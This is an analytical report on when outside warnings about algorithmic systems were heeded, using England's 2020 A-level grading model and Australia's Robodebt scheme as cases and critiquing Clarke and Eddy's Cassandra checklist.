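# When outside warnings about an algorithmic system are heeded and when they are ignored

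## What counts as an outside warning, and how can we tell whether it was right?

Public bodies and companies use software to grade students, calculate benefits and pick out people for fraud investigations. An outside warning occurs when someone who did not help build such a system, and has no authority over it, tells those who can change it in advance how it will fail or do harm. A few outside warnings have stopped a system, but others received a polite reply or none at all, and the failure followed.

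One forecast that came true concerned England's A-level grades in the summer of 2020. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, was using a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. Huy Duong, an IT consultant and father, used data from one slide of a 21 July Ofqual symposium to estimate that the model would lower nearly 40% of the grades. *An A\*, in Reputation Management* (Sherwood, 2021) recounts that The Guardian published the estimate on 7 August. When results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered 39.1% of some 700,000 teacher assessments and raised 2.2%, The Guardian (2020) reported from Ofqual's figures.

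Duong could work this out without seeing the model. Ofqual wanted a national spread of grades close to that of earlier years, and teachers had proposed higher grades. For example, teachers might propose 15 top grades where the past pattern allows 10, and 25 of the next grade where it allows 22. Five students then drop from the top grade to the next, which brings that grade to 30, so eight students must drop from it too. A small cut in the national average can therefore mean a lower grade for a large share of entries.

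Even so, the day after results, the government's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (Education Hub, 2020) called the 40% claim misleading because teachers' grades were only one part of the process. That objection is to the word "downgraded" and doesn't dispute the count. It has some merit, though, because lowering 39% of teachers' grades might have been fair if teachers had been too generous across the board. The number shows that Duong understood what the model would do, but the claim that it would lower the wrong students' grades needs separate evidence.

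### Three kinds of system

How much an outsider can foresee depends a good deal on what sort of system it is.

In some automated systems, officials set a fixed rule, a programmer turns it into code, and the computer applies it the same way to everybody. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes how programmers may mistranslate the policy, settle a vague point on their own authority, or write buggy code. The finished program also can't take account of facts that nobody anticipated. In one American system for deciding who gets a state-provided caregiver, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. An outsider who can read the rules can find a case like that by working through them by hand.

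Other systems use a statistical model to assign a grade or an amount. The model calculates each result from past data, such as the results of earlier students at the same school, rather than from a written rule that specifies it. To predict a failure in such a system, an outsider needs to know roughly what goes into the formula and to have some of the data.

A machine-learned risk score is a number that a system assigns to a person or case to decide whom officials investigate. Software searches old records for patterns that go with an outcome such as fraud, then scores new people by how well they fit those patterns. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) lists welfare fraud, unemployment fraud, pre-trial release and child welfare screening among the uses in which investigators found unintended and often biased behaviour. Outsiders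 have the least information in these cases because the patterns are not written in any regulation. A fraud score learned from past investigations also reflects whom officials chose to investigate, and nobody can check this without the records.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan divide these systems a little differently. They treat software that imitates human judgment, such as an automatic essay marker, as one category, and all systems that learn from data to predict an outcome as another. They would probably group Ofqual's model with the risk scores. The two are worth separating when studying warnings, because a parent can redo a grading formula by hand for one school but can't do that for a learned score.

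Outsiders can warn about a system only if they know it exists, and often they do not. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, found that many owners gave no public notice until a system was in use. Pittsburgh experimented with a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before a public report revealed it. Nobody outside could have warned about that system before it started, so the lack of an early warning is not evidence that the danger was hard to see.

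### Five tests for a case

A case is useful for studying outside warnings if it passes five tests:

1. The warning came from outside the project.
2. It came before the launch or the change that it concerned.
3. It reached a decision maker.
4. It was specific.
5. Later events, or other evidence, allow a comparison with what the outsider forecast.

Outsiders can be invited or uninvited. An invited outsider is one whom the organisation running the system asked for an assessment, such as a contracted tester or a member of an advisory panel. An uninvited outsider, such as a campaign group, an academic, a journalist or a person the system affects, warns without being asked. Duong was uninvited because Ofqual had not asked him, even though a parliamentary committee was taking written evidence. An invited tester may get to examine the model itself, but the organisation usually chooses the questions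 and may control what the tester can publish. Uninvited outsiders can say what they like, but they mostly have to work from incomplete information.

Employees are not outsiders, even when they go public. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) quotes Near and Miceli's established 1985 definition of whistleblowing, which covers disclosures by current or former members of an organisation about practices under their employer's control. Employees know more than outsiders and risk their jobs by speaking, which makes their warnings a good comparison. If a decision maker dismissed both staff and campaigners, the campaigners' lack of inside knowledge cannot fully explain why they failed.

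Launch means the moment a system, or a change to it, first affects people outside a test. For the A-level grades, that was 13 August, when students received them. The estimate in the Guardian appeared six days earlier, which left time to postpone the results but little else. Duong's earlier warnings, which he dates from April, left about four months. A warning about a system already in use can also count as coming before launch if it precedes a later change, such as an extension to new groups of people.

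The decision maker is the person or body able to stop, delay or change the system. A parliamentary committee that can only recommend does not qualify because it lacks veto power, meaning the legal, financial or technical ability of someone outside the project to stop it. This test is often the hardest to check. In a comment under Sherwood's article, Duong writes that he contacted Ofqual directly and that "Ofqual would not listen", but his own account is the only evidence for the spring. The evidence for August is better because Ofqual responded publicly to the press coverage.

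A warning is specific if the outsider names the mechanism of failure or the people it will harm. "Algorithms are unfair" is too vague to score. In research on preventing wars, Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, similarly distinguish signs of trouble from warnings.

Duong's written evidence to the committee, *COVID-19’s effects 2020 A-level grades for Matthews Arnold School in Oxford*, is about as specific as an outsider can be. He understood that Ofqual would hold each school's grades in each subject close to its 2017 to 2019 results, and he used one ordinary state school's results to show how little three years of data could establish. Across all subjects, the share of entries with the top grade had varied by a factor of three. In Further Maths, with four or five students a year, it went from 40% to 0% and back to 40%. In French it was 0% for two years and then 100%, when a single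 student sat the exam. Duong wrote that one can expect close to 100 heads from 200 coin tosses, but that it would be "ill-advised and dictatorial" to insist that four tosses give exactly two. He concluded that the method could not both be fair to individuals and control grade inflation nationally. Refining the model would not help, because the data it needed did not exist.

If that argument is right, the model should do worse where groups are smaller. Ofqual published its own test results on the day the grades came out, and Duong reports them in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*. In a group of 49 biology students, each grade had almost a 35% chance of differing from the one an exam would have given. In a group of 24, the chance was 45%. In French the model was wrong about half the time. Duong was checking his own forecast, but he used Ofqual's figures. Some of the error comes from the exams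 themselves, whose grades Sherwood estimates are only 75% reliable, but that would not obviously explain why the smaller group fared worse. So the warning about the mechanism holds up, and it is better evidence of harm than the famous 39%.

A warning is harder to check when the decision maker acts on it. If they cancel the system, nobody can observe whether it would have failed as forecast or whether the warning was a false alarm. The evidence then has to come from a pilot, test data or a similar system elsewhere.

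Hindsight also distorts the record. Meyer, De Franco and Otto found that warnings about violent conflict were rarely as clear or as numerous at the time as they later seem, and people mostly remember the ones that came true. The safeguard is to score a warning on the contents of a dated text written before the outcome.

### Heeded, acknowledged only, ignored

A decision maker heeded a warning if they stopped, delayed or changed the system in the respect the outsider named and the record links the change to the warning. They merely acknowledged it if they gave a reply or a meeting but changed nothing the warning was about. They ignored it if it reached them and they neither made a change nor gave a reasoned reply.

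A warning can draw a public reply without changing the system. In *Looking ahead to A level results* (2020), published three days before the results, Ofqual responded to the talk of lowered grades. It compared the process to the yearly moderation of coursework, reported that teachers had admitted to erring on the side of generosity, expected the great majority of adjustments to be within one grade, and pointed schools to an appeals system. The forecast was correct. According to Research Professional News, the model lowered 35.6% of grades by one step, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. But the forecast was also compatible with Duong's estimate that nearly 40% would fall, and one grade is decisive for a student who needs an A. Ofqual's post shows that the criticism had reached the regulator, but the criticism changed nothing in the model, so the August estimate counts as acknowledged only.

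The government scrapped the calculated grades within days. This does not count as heeding the earlier warnings, because by then students had received the grades and the failure was public.

These labels describe how an official responded to a warning. They don't indicate whether the response was right. An official who answers a false alarm with good reasons and changes nothing has done the right thing, and one who heeds it may have abandoned a useful system.

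### Clarke and Eddy's scheme

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, who runs a business intelligence firm, tried to work out which warnings deserve attention. They call an expert whose correct warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the princess in Greek myth who foresaw disasters but could persuade nobody. Their checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", has four components, quoted in The Washington Times (2017): the warning itself, meaning the threat or risk; the decision makers or audience "who must react"; the predictor "or possible Cassandra"; and "the critics who disparage or reject the warning". The user rates each component high, medium, low or absent, using 24 factors grouped under the four components.

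Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, explains several of the factors. "Initial occurrence syndrome" means that the predicted event has never happened before. "Diffusion of responsibility" means that each decision maker leaves the problem to someone else, "agenda inertia" that they have too much else to attend to, and "complexity mismatch" that they lack the expertise to follow the data. Clarke and Eddy also warn against "satisficing", in which officials order further study or take a step too small for the threat, which comes close to only acknowledging the warning. Clarke told MIT News that predictors with a real warning give their data to other experts and invite them to disprove it.

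The list is a decent guide to what to look at, but it has a basic fault as a test of who is right, because it confuses whether a warning is correct with whether an organisation will listen to it. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke writes that the shared attributes should separate a person likely to be right from a baseless scaremonger. Yet agenda inertia and diffusion of responsibility predict only that an organisation will fail to listen, since an overloaded official overlooks false alarms as readily as true ones.

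The ratings also depend heavily on who makes them. Garber notes that Clarke and Eddy accept this and prefer an analyst's judgment to a formula. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a professional investor applied the scheme to the warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund was a fraud. Ten factors supported the warnings, eight clearly did not and six were unclear. The predictor scored high, the decision makers moderate, and the warning and its critics low. With these ratings, the scheme would have given somewhat low priority to a true warning. The reviewer suspects that Clarke and Eddy would have rated some factors differently.

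Garber observes that decisions of this kind usually depend on who has power and what incentives they have to act, and Clarke and Eddy offer little on either. The gap is wide for automated systems. Officials warned of a hurricane or a tsunami have only to prepare for it, whereas a grading model does harm because somebody decides to use it. The body that receives the warning has often chosen the system, holds the test results and would have to answer for a delay. Sherwood writes that Ofqual withheld the details of its model until results day, although the Commons Education Committee had called on 11 July for their immediate publication. None of the 24 factors covers veto power or a decision maker who controls the evidence that the outsider needs.

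Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras are also mostly credentialed experts in the field they warn about. Duong, an IT consultant writing about exam statistics, might well score low on the "proven technical expert" criterion. A benefits claimant who notices that the sums in a letter are wrong would score even lower, but may still be the first person to see the fault.

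## Why did warnings about the 2020 exam grading algorithms fail in England?

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams in England. Universities choose their students largely by A-levels, which students usually take at 18, so Ofqual had to produce grades some other way. Much of what went wrong followed from an instruction that Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, sent Ofqual on 31 March. *Knowledge, Expertise and Policy in the Examinations crisis in England*, by Ozga, Baird and colleagues, quotes him telling Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the spread of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

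### How the model set a grade

Ofqual asked every school for two things in each subject: the grade that each student would most likely have got, and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. It wanted the ranking because research suggests that teachers are better at putting students in order than at predicting their results. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, which came out on results day, sets out the rest of the procedure. Simplified a little, it goes like this:

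1. Take the school's A-level results in the subject over the previous three years, and find the share of students who reached each grade or better.
2. Find out how A-level grades across the country relate to GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16. Ofqual sorted students into ten bands by their average GCSE score and counted how many in each band went on to each A-level grade.
3. Use this national pattern to predict grades for the school's earlier students, and then for this year's class. The gap between the two predictions shows how much stronger or weaker this year's class looks.
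4. Add the gap to the school's past results, scaling it down if some students have no GCSE record.
5. Hand out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
6. Put students from all schools on one notional mark scale, and move the grade boundaries until the national results come close to what GCSE scores predict.

Steps 1 to 4 amount to one formula, P = c + r(q − p). Here c is the share of the school's past students who reached a given grade or better, p is the national prediction for those past students, and q is the prediction for the current class. The proportion of students with GCSE records is calculated for both the past and current groups, and r is the lower of the two.

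Suppose a class of 20 is taking a subject that 60 students at the school took over the previous three years.

| Grade | Earlier students (of 60) | Share with this grade or better | Places in this year's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 3 | 5% | 1 |
| A | 9 | 20% | 2–4 |
| B | 18 | 50% | 5–10 |
| C | 15 | 75% | 11–15 |
| D | 9 | 90% | 16–18 |
| E | 3 | 95% | 19 |
| U (fail) | 3 | 100% | 20 |

If this year's students did about as well in their GCSEs as earlier students did, the last column gives every student's grade, apart from any small shift in the national grade boundaries.

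Now suppose the class is somewhat stronger, so that the national pattern predicts an A or better for 24% of it, compared with 18% for the earlier students. Of the 20 students, 18 have GCSE records, so r is 0.9. The share with an A or better becomes 20 + 0.9 × (24 − 18) = 25.4%, which is five students instead of four. The fifth-ranked student moves up from a B to an A, while the sixth gets a B even if the teacher proposed an A.

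At the bottom of the class, the predicted pass rate might rise from 97% to 98%. That raises the school's figure from 95% to 95.9%, which still means 19 of 20 students pass. The student in last place therefore fails because three people failed the subject at that school in earlier years. The teacher may have had good evidence for proposing a D, but the calculation doesn't use proposed grades for a class of this size.

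For small classes the statistics are too weak to support this, as Ofqual recognised. It calculated a kind of average (the harmonic mean) of this year's entry and the total entry over the earlier years. Above 15 on this measure, grades came from the model alone. Below a lower threshold, which Ofqual put at 5 in one of the versions it tested, students received their teachers' grades, and in between, their results combined the two. The class of 20 scores 30, so its teachers' grades are not used. A class of five with 15 predecessors scores 7.5, and with those thresholds its teachers' grades would carry three quarters of the weight. A school with a steady intake would be graded by the model alone from ten students a year.

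This rule partly answers Duong's complaint about drawing conclusions from a French class of one. But it was unfair in a new way, because teachers' grades were generous on the whole and only small classes kept them. Ofqual considered marking down the larger classes to compensate, but decided against it because that would have punished students who had gained nothing. The decision was defensible, but its effect was visible in the share of entries graded A or better, which rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

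### Who warned, and about what

The earliest warning came from Ofqual itself, whose officials told ministers in writing on 16 March that moderating teachers' estimates fairly for all students would be "challenging, if not impossible". Julie Swan, an Ofqual director, described this advice to MPs on the Education Committee on 2 September (*The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). She said a paper for ministers on 1 May also raised the risk of widespread dissatisfaction. On 7 August Ofqual briefed the prime minister's office on the dangers to unusually able students and to schools that expected better results than before.

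None of this counts as an outside warning, but it rules out the excuse that ministers did not know about problems until a couple of days after the results. FE Week noted in its report of the hearing that ministers, and Williamson in particular, had maintained this. Swan said the schools minister was meeting Ofqual every week.

Outsiders had a formal chance to object in April, when Ofqual consulted the public on the model's principles and received more than 12,000 responses. Ozga and colleagues found that respondents raised concerns about the use of past results, about high achievers at schools with weak records, and about small specialist providers whose results swing from year to year. People made the same complaints in August, this time about real students.

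On 15 June, FFT Education Datalab, a group that analyses school data, published a report on GCSE grades. A comment on the report estimated that "approximately 37%" of grades might be lowered, which Sherwood (2020), in *The exams catastrophe*, calls the earliest warning. It isn't clear that the figure was the group's own forecast, and nobody can properly check its accuracy, because the government dropped the model before GCSE students received their results. Still, someone had worked out the rough scale of the problem seven weeks before Duong's A-level estimate reached the newspapers.

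MPs on the Education Committee followed on 11 July with *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020). They feared that the system would be biased against young people from poorer families and from ethnic minorities, according to Tes' *MPs warn of 2020 GCSE and A-level grading bias* (2020). They called on Ofqual to publish the model so that outsiders could scrutinise it, Dickens reported in Schools Week. A study released at the same time by SchoolDash, another education data firm, found that thousands of pupils at fast-improving schools could lose out because the model would hold them to their schools' older results, Schools Week reported.

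SchoolDash's forecast follows almost directly from the formula. If a school's share of A grades rose from 10% to 20% to 30% over three years, with classes of equal size, the model starts from the average, 20%. It would raise that figure for better GCSE scores but not for better A-level teaching.

It is harder to judge whether the MPs' forecast of bias came true. Government figures showed that the share of students from the poorest backgrounds with a grade C or above was 10.42 percentage points lower under the model than under teachers' grades, compared with 8.34 points lower for those from the richest. When Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, put these numbers to Ofqual, its research director Michelle Meadows replied that the grade a student ends up with is what matters. The gaps between groups in final grades had moved about as much as they do in any year. The Office for Statistics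 Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of the grading models in all four UK nations, also reports that the gaps did not widen. Both sets of figures can be right, because if teachers had been more optimistic about their poorer students, a model that restores the usual pattern will cut those students' grades by more. So the model carried existing inequality forward without adding much to it, which is a weaker charge than the committee's.

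The warning about able students at weak schools was correct, and Ofqual knew it. Meadows told the Education Committee that Ofqual had judged about 0.2% of results to be potentially anomalous. If the same rate held for A-levels alone, that would be about 1,400 of 718,276 grades. Ofqual's lawyers advised that using a rule to correct such results beforehand would require arbitrary judgments, so Ofqual relied on appeals.

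Ofqual's count covered only the most obvious anomalies. Its chair, Roger Taylor, accepted at the hearing that other students would get one grade less than they expected, lose a university place and find this "fundamentally unjust". Duong's 40% referred to these students, but a search for anomalies doesn't find them because nobody can say which of them would have got the higher grade in an exam.

The Education Committee got very little from Ofqual before results day. On 15 July Ofqual would not commit to publishing the model before the results, according to Tes' *Release of GCSE grading details may come after results* (2020). Six days later it released an outline of the method and an early indication of national results, and it wrote to Halfon that a full response would come in September, after students had their grades. On 12 August, the day before results, Halfon (2020) was still warning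 of "a huge social injustice". The committee published Ofqual's response on 24 September, more than five weeks after the government had abandoned the model.

Taylor gave MPs two reasons for the secrecy. Until June, publishing details might have influenced the grades that teachers submitted. After June, a school with the full method could have worked out its students' results before results day. The first reason is good. The second has some merit, but it implies that the critics were right on their main point, that the grades depended on data the school already had and hardly at all on anything the student could still do. It also doesn't explain why Ofqual could not show the method in confidence to more statisticians.

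### The Royal Statistical Society's offer

The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, tried to join that group. It wrote to Ofqual in April about the difficulties of estimating grades and offered help, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*. In evidence to the Education Committee, the society said that outside advisers who understood statistics were vital, and suggested that involving them might prevent a serious challenge to the method later.

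The Society welcomed Ofqual's advisory group but thought that too few of its members were independent of government and the exam regulators, so it proposed two of its Fellows. Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they never joined the group. Ashby and Witherspoon, the Society's president and vice-president, described this exchange in a letter of 14 August. They accepted that advisers should not comment publicly during the work, but the terms gave them "real concern". Ofqual's *Non Disclosure Agreement* (2020) is dated 31 March, the day of Williamson's instruction, and covers confidential information about the award of the 2020 grades. Civil Service World called it a five-year gag in a headline.

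Taylor disputed the Society's account in a letter of 21 August (Ofqual, 2020). He accused the Society of causing "widespread misunderstanding and suspicion" and argued that the existing advisers would never have agreed to the restrictions it alleged. Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) replied three days later that they had wanted to know, among other things, whether the minutes would record an adviser's dissent.

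There is little evidence that Ofqual turned away the people who could have saved it. Meadows told MPs that one of the advisory group's ten members sat on the Society's own education policy group, and that only one came from an organisation associated with the exam boards. Ozga and colleagues consider such agreements standard practice and the group well qualified, although one of them, Baird, was a member of the group and so isn't a neutral judge. They are more critical of how Ofqual's Standards Advisory Group was treated. That group included academic experts on assessment, but it did not meet while Ofqual was developing the model.

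One person involved in the regulation said that the question had become "can we make this work, rather than is this the right thing". Two more statisticians bound by a confidentiality agreement would probably have helped with the first question but not the second. They could have done more good by explaining publicly, in May or June, how uncertain any individual student's grade would be, but the agreement would have prevented this.

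The Royal Statistical Society continued to warn from outside, and a week before England's results it published its *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020), stressing that its views were not hindsight because it had raised them since Ofqual's earliest consultations. In experiments, people discount criticism more readily when it comes from outsiders. That may have played a part here, but ministers took no more notice of Ofqual's own warnings than of the Society's.

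### The results and the reversal

The model did well on 13 August by the measure Williamson had set. It left 58.7% of teachers' A-level grades unchanged and lowered about 39%. The share of entries with an A or better rose by only 2.4 percentage points on 2019.

Christian Wakeford, an MP on the committee, described a college where the model had marked down more than 70% of students, and straight-A students who had received Ds. Newspapers reported many such cases, and parents whose children had lost university places wrote to their MPs.

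On 12 August Williamson announced a remedy that the government had prepared in a hurry. Students could replace their calculated grade with a "valid" mock exam result, or sit a real exam in the autumn. Ofqual had doubts about using mocks because few students had taken a complete set under exam conditions. It still published rules for appeals based on mock results at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. According to Taylor, Ofqual had agreed the rules with Williamson's office, but Williamson rang that evening to object. The board met at around ten o'clock and Ofqual took the rules down.

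By then Ofqual expected appeals to give 85% to 90% of candidates, in effect, their teachers' grades, but a few were left out because they had no mock result to use. On Sunday 16 August Ofqual gave up, and the next day the government announced that teachers' grades would stand. Nothing in this sequence suggests that the earlier warnings prompted the change.

### Ofqual's defence

Taylor had a stronger case at the September hearing than the headlines suggested. Ofqual had told ministers that the best option was to hold exams with students spaced apart, the second best was to delay them, and the third was to use calculated grades. It had also raised the idea of a teacher's certificate that wouldn't be presented as an exam grade. Ministers then cancelled the exams without consulting Ofqual further.

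Teachers' grades also caused problems. Schools had no common standard, so some graded much more optimistically than others. By Ofqual's figures, using teachers' grades for everyone would raise the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%. After the reversal, the share of grades at A or above rose from 25.2% to about 37.7%. Some teachers had held back because they believed, wrongly according to Swan, that they could not propose more top grades than their school had received before. Their students now competed for university places against students from less scrupulous schools. David Simmonds, another committee member, received more complaints about the reversal than about the original results.

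Taylor also rejected the idea that a better algorithm would have been fair. He asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably call themselves A students, but in a normal year about 200 will have a bad day and get a B. A model that keeps national results steady has to give 200 of them a B even though none of them had a bad day, and better statistics can't make that acceptable to those 200.

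Ofqual's accuracy tests partly support him. It ran about a dozen candidate models on 2019 data and compared the predictions with students' actual grades. With the smallest groups excluded, the chosen model came within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual judged the model's accuracy to be broadly similar to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. However, the comparison assumes that teachers ranked their students correctly, which nobody could check in 2020.

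The defence is weakest on what Ofqual could have refused to do. Taylor explained that Ofqual may decline a minister's direction that directly contradicts its legal duties, one of which is to award grades that command public confidence. Ofqual had identified the risk to public confidence in its paper of 1 May. Taylor thought that refusing on a forecast that confidence would suffer would have gone beyond a regulator's proper role, and perhaps it would have. But this left ministers responsible for the aim and Ofqual responsible for the method. Critics of the method were told that the aim required it, while ministers could leave the method to the experts. This fits what Clarke and Eddy call "diffusion of responsibility".

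The plan had also lost its fallback for students who received a wrong grade. In March, officials expected that these students could sit an exam in the autumn and take up a university place in January. But schools stayed closed, and nobody arranged for late entry. Taylor told MPs that by July the autumn exams were no longer a reasonable alternative. Officials carried on with the plan even though the case for calculated grades was now much weaker than when they had accepted it in the spring.

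### Scotland's failure as a warning

Scotland had its own exam body and grading model, and its results came out before England's. Its grades caused the same kind of outrage as England's later did, and Scottish ministers dropped them shortly before England's results were due. This was a very clear warning, because a similar system had just failed in public.

Jonathan Gullis, an MP on the committee, asked Ofqual what it had done in response. Taylor answered that the initial anger in Scotland came from a belief that the model had penalised disadvantaged communities, and that Ofqual was confident its own model did not. He said that ministers had to agree any change of policy, and that they chose the appeal based on mock exams. He added that Scotland had given more weight to teachers' grades, which had not made the results any more acceptable.

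That last observation should have worried Ofqual more than it did. If a model that gave more weight to teachers' judgements had still failed, the trouble probably lay in something both countries shared, such as giving students grades that depended on other people's results. Ofqual settled on the explanation that didn't apply to England. An organisation that has spent months testing its system can usually find some difference between that system and the one that failed, and the difference may be real, as it was here.

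Lack of time only partly explains why the warnings failed. A few days were not enough to build a new model, but the exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June, and the government switched to them within four days of the results. Wales and Northern Ireland had the same notice from Scotland, but they also went ahead with their models and later reissued grades based on what schools had submitted.

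Ministers abandoned the calculated grades for England's GCSEs before any student received one. Those results were due on 20 August, a week after the A-levels. By then the A-level grades had failed under the same regulator and the same ministers, with essentially the same method, so nobody could blame a peculiarity of another country's system. The political damage from carrying on was also plain. On this evidence, another body's failure works as a warning when the decision maker can't explain it away and has an alternative ready to use. Before England's A-level results, ministers had an alternative ready but could still explain the other country's failure away.

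### The 2021 review

No outside public body was responsible for checking the model before it was used. On 12 August the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, said that its role did not include regulating how public bodies use models in their operations. Two days later the Royal Statistical Society asked the office for a review (*RSS welcomes publication of OSR review*).

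The Office for Statistics Regulation did not judge how well any of the four regulators had performed. It found that their staff had acted with honesty and integrity, and that winning public confidence for a model of this kind was always going to be extremely difficult. But its criticisms were close to what outsiders had been arguing since April. It found that the regulators had placed great confidence in a model's ability to predict a single grade for each student, and had not fully communicated how uncertain those grades were. It also found that there was limited agreement among statisticians on the method, and that the regulators had not shown it to the widest possible range of experts.

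The review's strongest criticism concerns individual cases. The regulators had checked their results mainly in aggregate, with little human review of individual students' grades before results day, and had left the rest to appeals. The reviewers thought it "predictable" that the press would focus on students whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions. Where the regulators had tested whether the public would accept the approach, they had asked mostly about how grades would be calculated and much less about how it would affect individual students.

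Public confidence is a slightly odd standard for judging a grading model, because people might accept a well-explained model that gives many students the wrong grade and reject a fairly accurate one. But the reviewers' advice goes beyond presentation. They advise ministers to consider whether a model is the right approach at all, to make clear who is accountable for the aim and who for the method, and to check regularly whether the model will still do what they want. July 2020 would have been a good time for such a check, because by then the autumn exams were no longer a realistic second chance.

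## Who warned about Australia's Robodebt scheme, and why did it run until 2019?

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government, starting in 2015, used tax records to claim back welfare payments. The Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and the law behind it, while the Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered debts. Staff at Human Services came up with the scheme, which was to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that the government hoped to save over five years from a package of welfare measures.

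Robodebt applied a fixed rule, and anyone who knew the rule could have shown with simple arithmetic that it would charge people for debts they didn't owe. But the proposal that went to Cabinet left the rule out, and nobody consulted the welfare groups that would have spotted the problem.

### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's figures came from employers, who often reported only a total for the financial year. Human Services compared this total with the income the person had declared and asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't, software divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their actual income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, describes this process in an overview of its findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*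 (2023). The software also averaged the income of people who went online and confirmed that the annual total was correct, as it often was.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights of work, loses the job, and then claims benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and then lose 50 cents of it for each further dollar they earn.

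| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | – | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | – | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | – | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850, and a 10% penalty raises the bill to A$6,435. The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The false debt grows with the wage in the old job, and if the person had earned A$28,600 or more before that job ended, the calculation would reclaim the entire benefit.

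Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the software usually spread income over the period the employer gave. But employers only had to give the financial year.

Before Robodebt, Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years. It treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate, and staff checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, contacting employers where necessary. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. Some of the wages were five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months.

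### Warnings inside the government

In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated in this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). On 16 January 2015, a colleague emailed Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, strongly advising against the proposal. Wilson later agreed that the legal advice described in the email was "unequivocal".

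Human Services had its own evidence from 2014, when its staff compared averaged debts with debts they had worked out by hand and found that just over 95% differed. Some of the differences may have been trivial, but the department had good reason to find out because it was about to give up most of its manual checks. Some of its officials doubted that the proposal was ready, but amid pressure to find savings, their concerns went "either unexpressed or unheard".

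Human Services dealt with the legal objection by rewording the proposal. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received a minute that still mentioned a need for new legislation, and agreed that the departments should work on it. By 3 March the version for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It wrongly stated that officials would assess income the same way as before and that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

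Investigators disagree about whom Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intended to mislead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that he intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The Royal Commission had concluded that he also set out to mislead Cabinet. The anti-corruption investigators were not satisfied that he did, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the law didn't need to change.

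Social Services was the only body that both understood the problem and had the standing to insist on a change in the law, but it stopped objecting. These warnings all came from inside government. The public heard in the May 2015 budget about a package for "enhancing … fraud prevention and debt recovery", which was too vague for anyone to give a specific warning. Ministers could not learn about averaging even from their own Cabinet papers, so a welfare group reading the budget had little chance of finding out about it.

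Human Services then ran a pilot on 2,600 people in May and June 2015. About 60% did not respond to its letters, far more than the budget had assumed. Many of the addresses were years out of date. Officials described averaging as a last resort for people who did not respond, but the pilot showed that most people would not respond. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it. The Royal Commission thought Campbell might have heard the results orally instead.

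### The first outside warnings

Human Services began using the rule at scale on 1 July 2015, with staff processing the cases by hand. It added an online system in July 2016 and expanded it in September, when letters rose from about 1,000 in a limited release to 20,000 a week. For more than a year, therefore, a warning could have prevented the worst of the damage. During that time Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told supervisors that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, began complaining to ministers and the Ombudsman in 2016, after distressed constituents came to his office.

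The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to Alan Tudge, the human services minister, in December 2016. ACOSS explained that averaging produced inaccurate debts because it used averages in place of people's real fortnightly incomes. It also objected to penalties on people the department might never have reached, the difficulty of finding old payslips, faults in the website, and debt collectors who arrived without warning.

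Tudge fixed some of the practical problems. From February 2017 a staff member had to act before the system could average someone's income, and for about six months the department suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not completed a review. But the Royal Commission found that Tudge did nothing about the two fundamental complaints, averaging itself and the demand that recipients disprove the debt. In this report's terms, he heeded the warning about the website but only acknowledged the one about averaging. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people already had debts based on averaged income, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online system.

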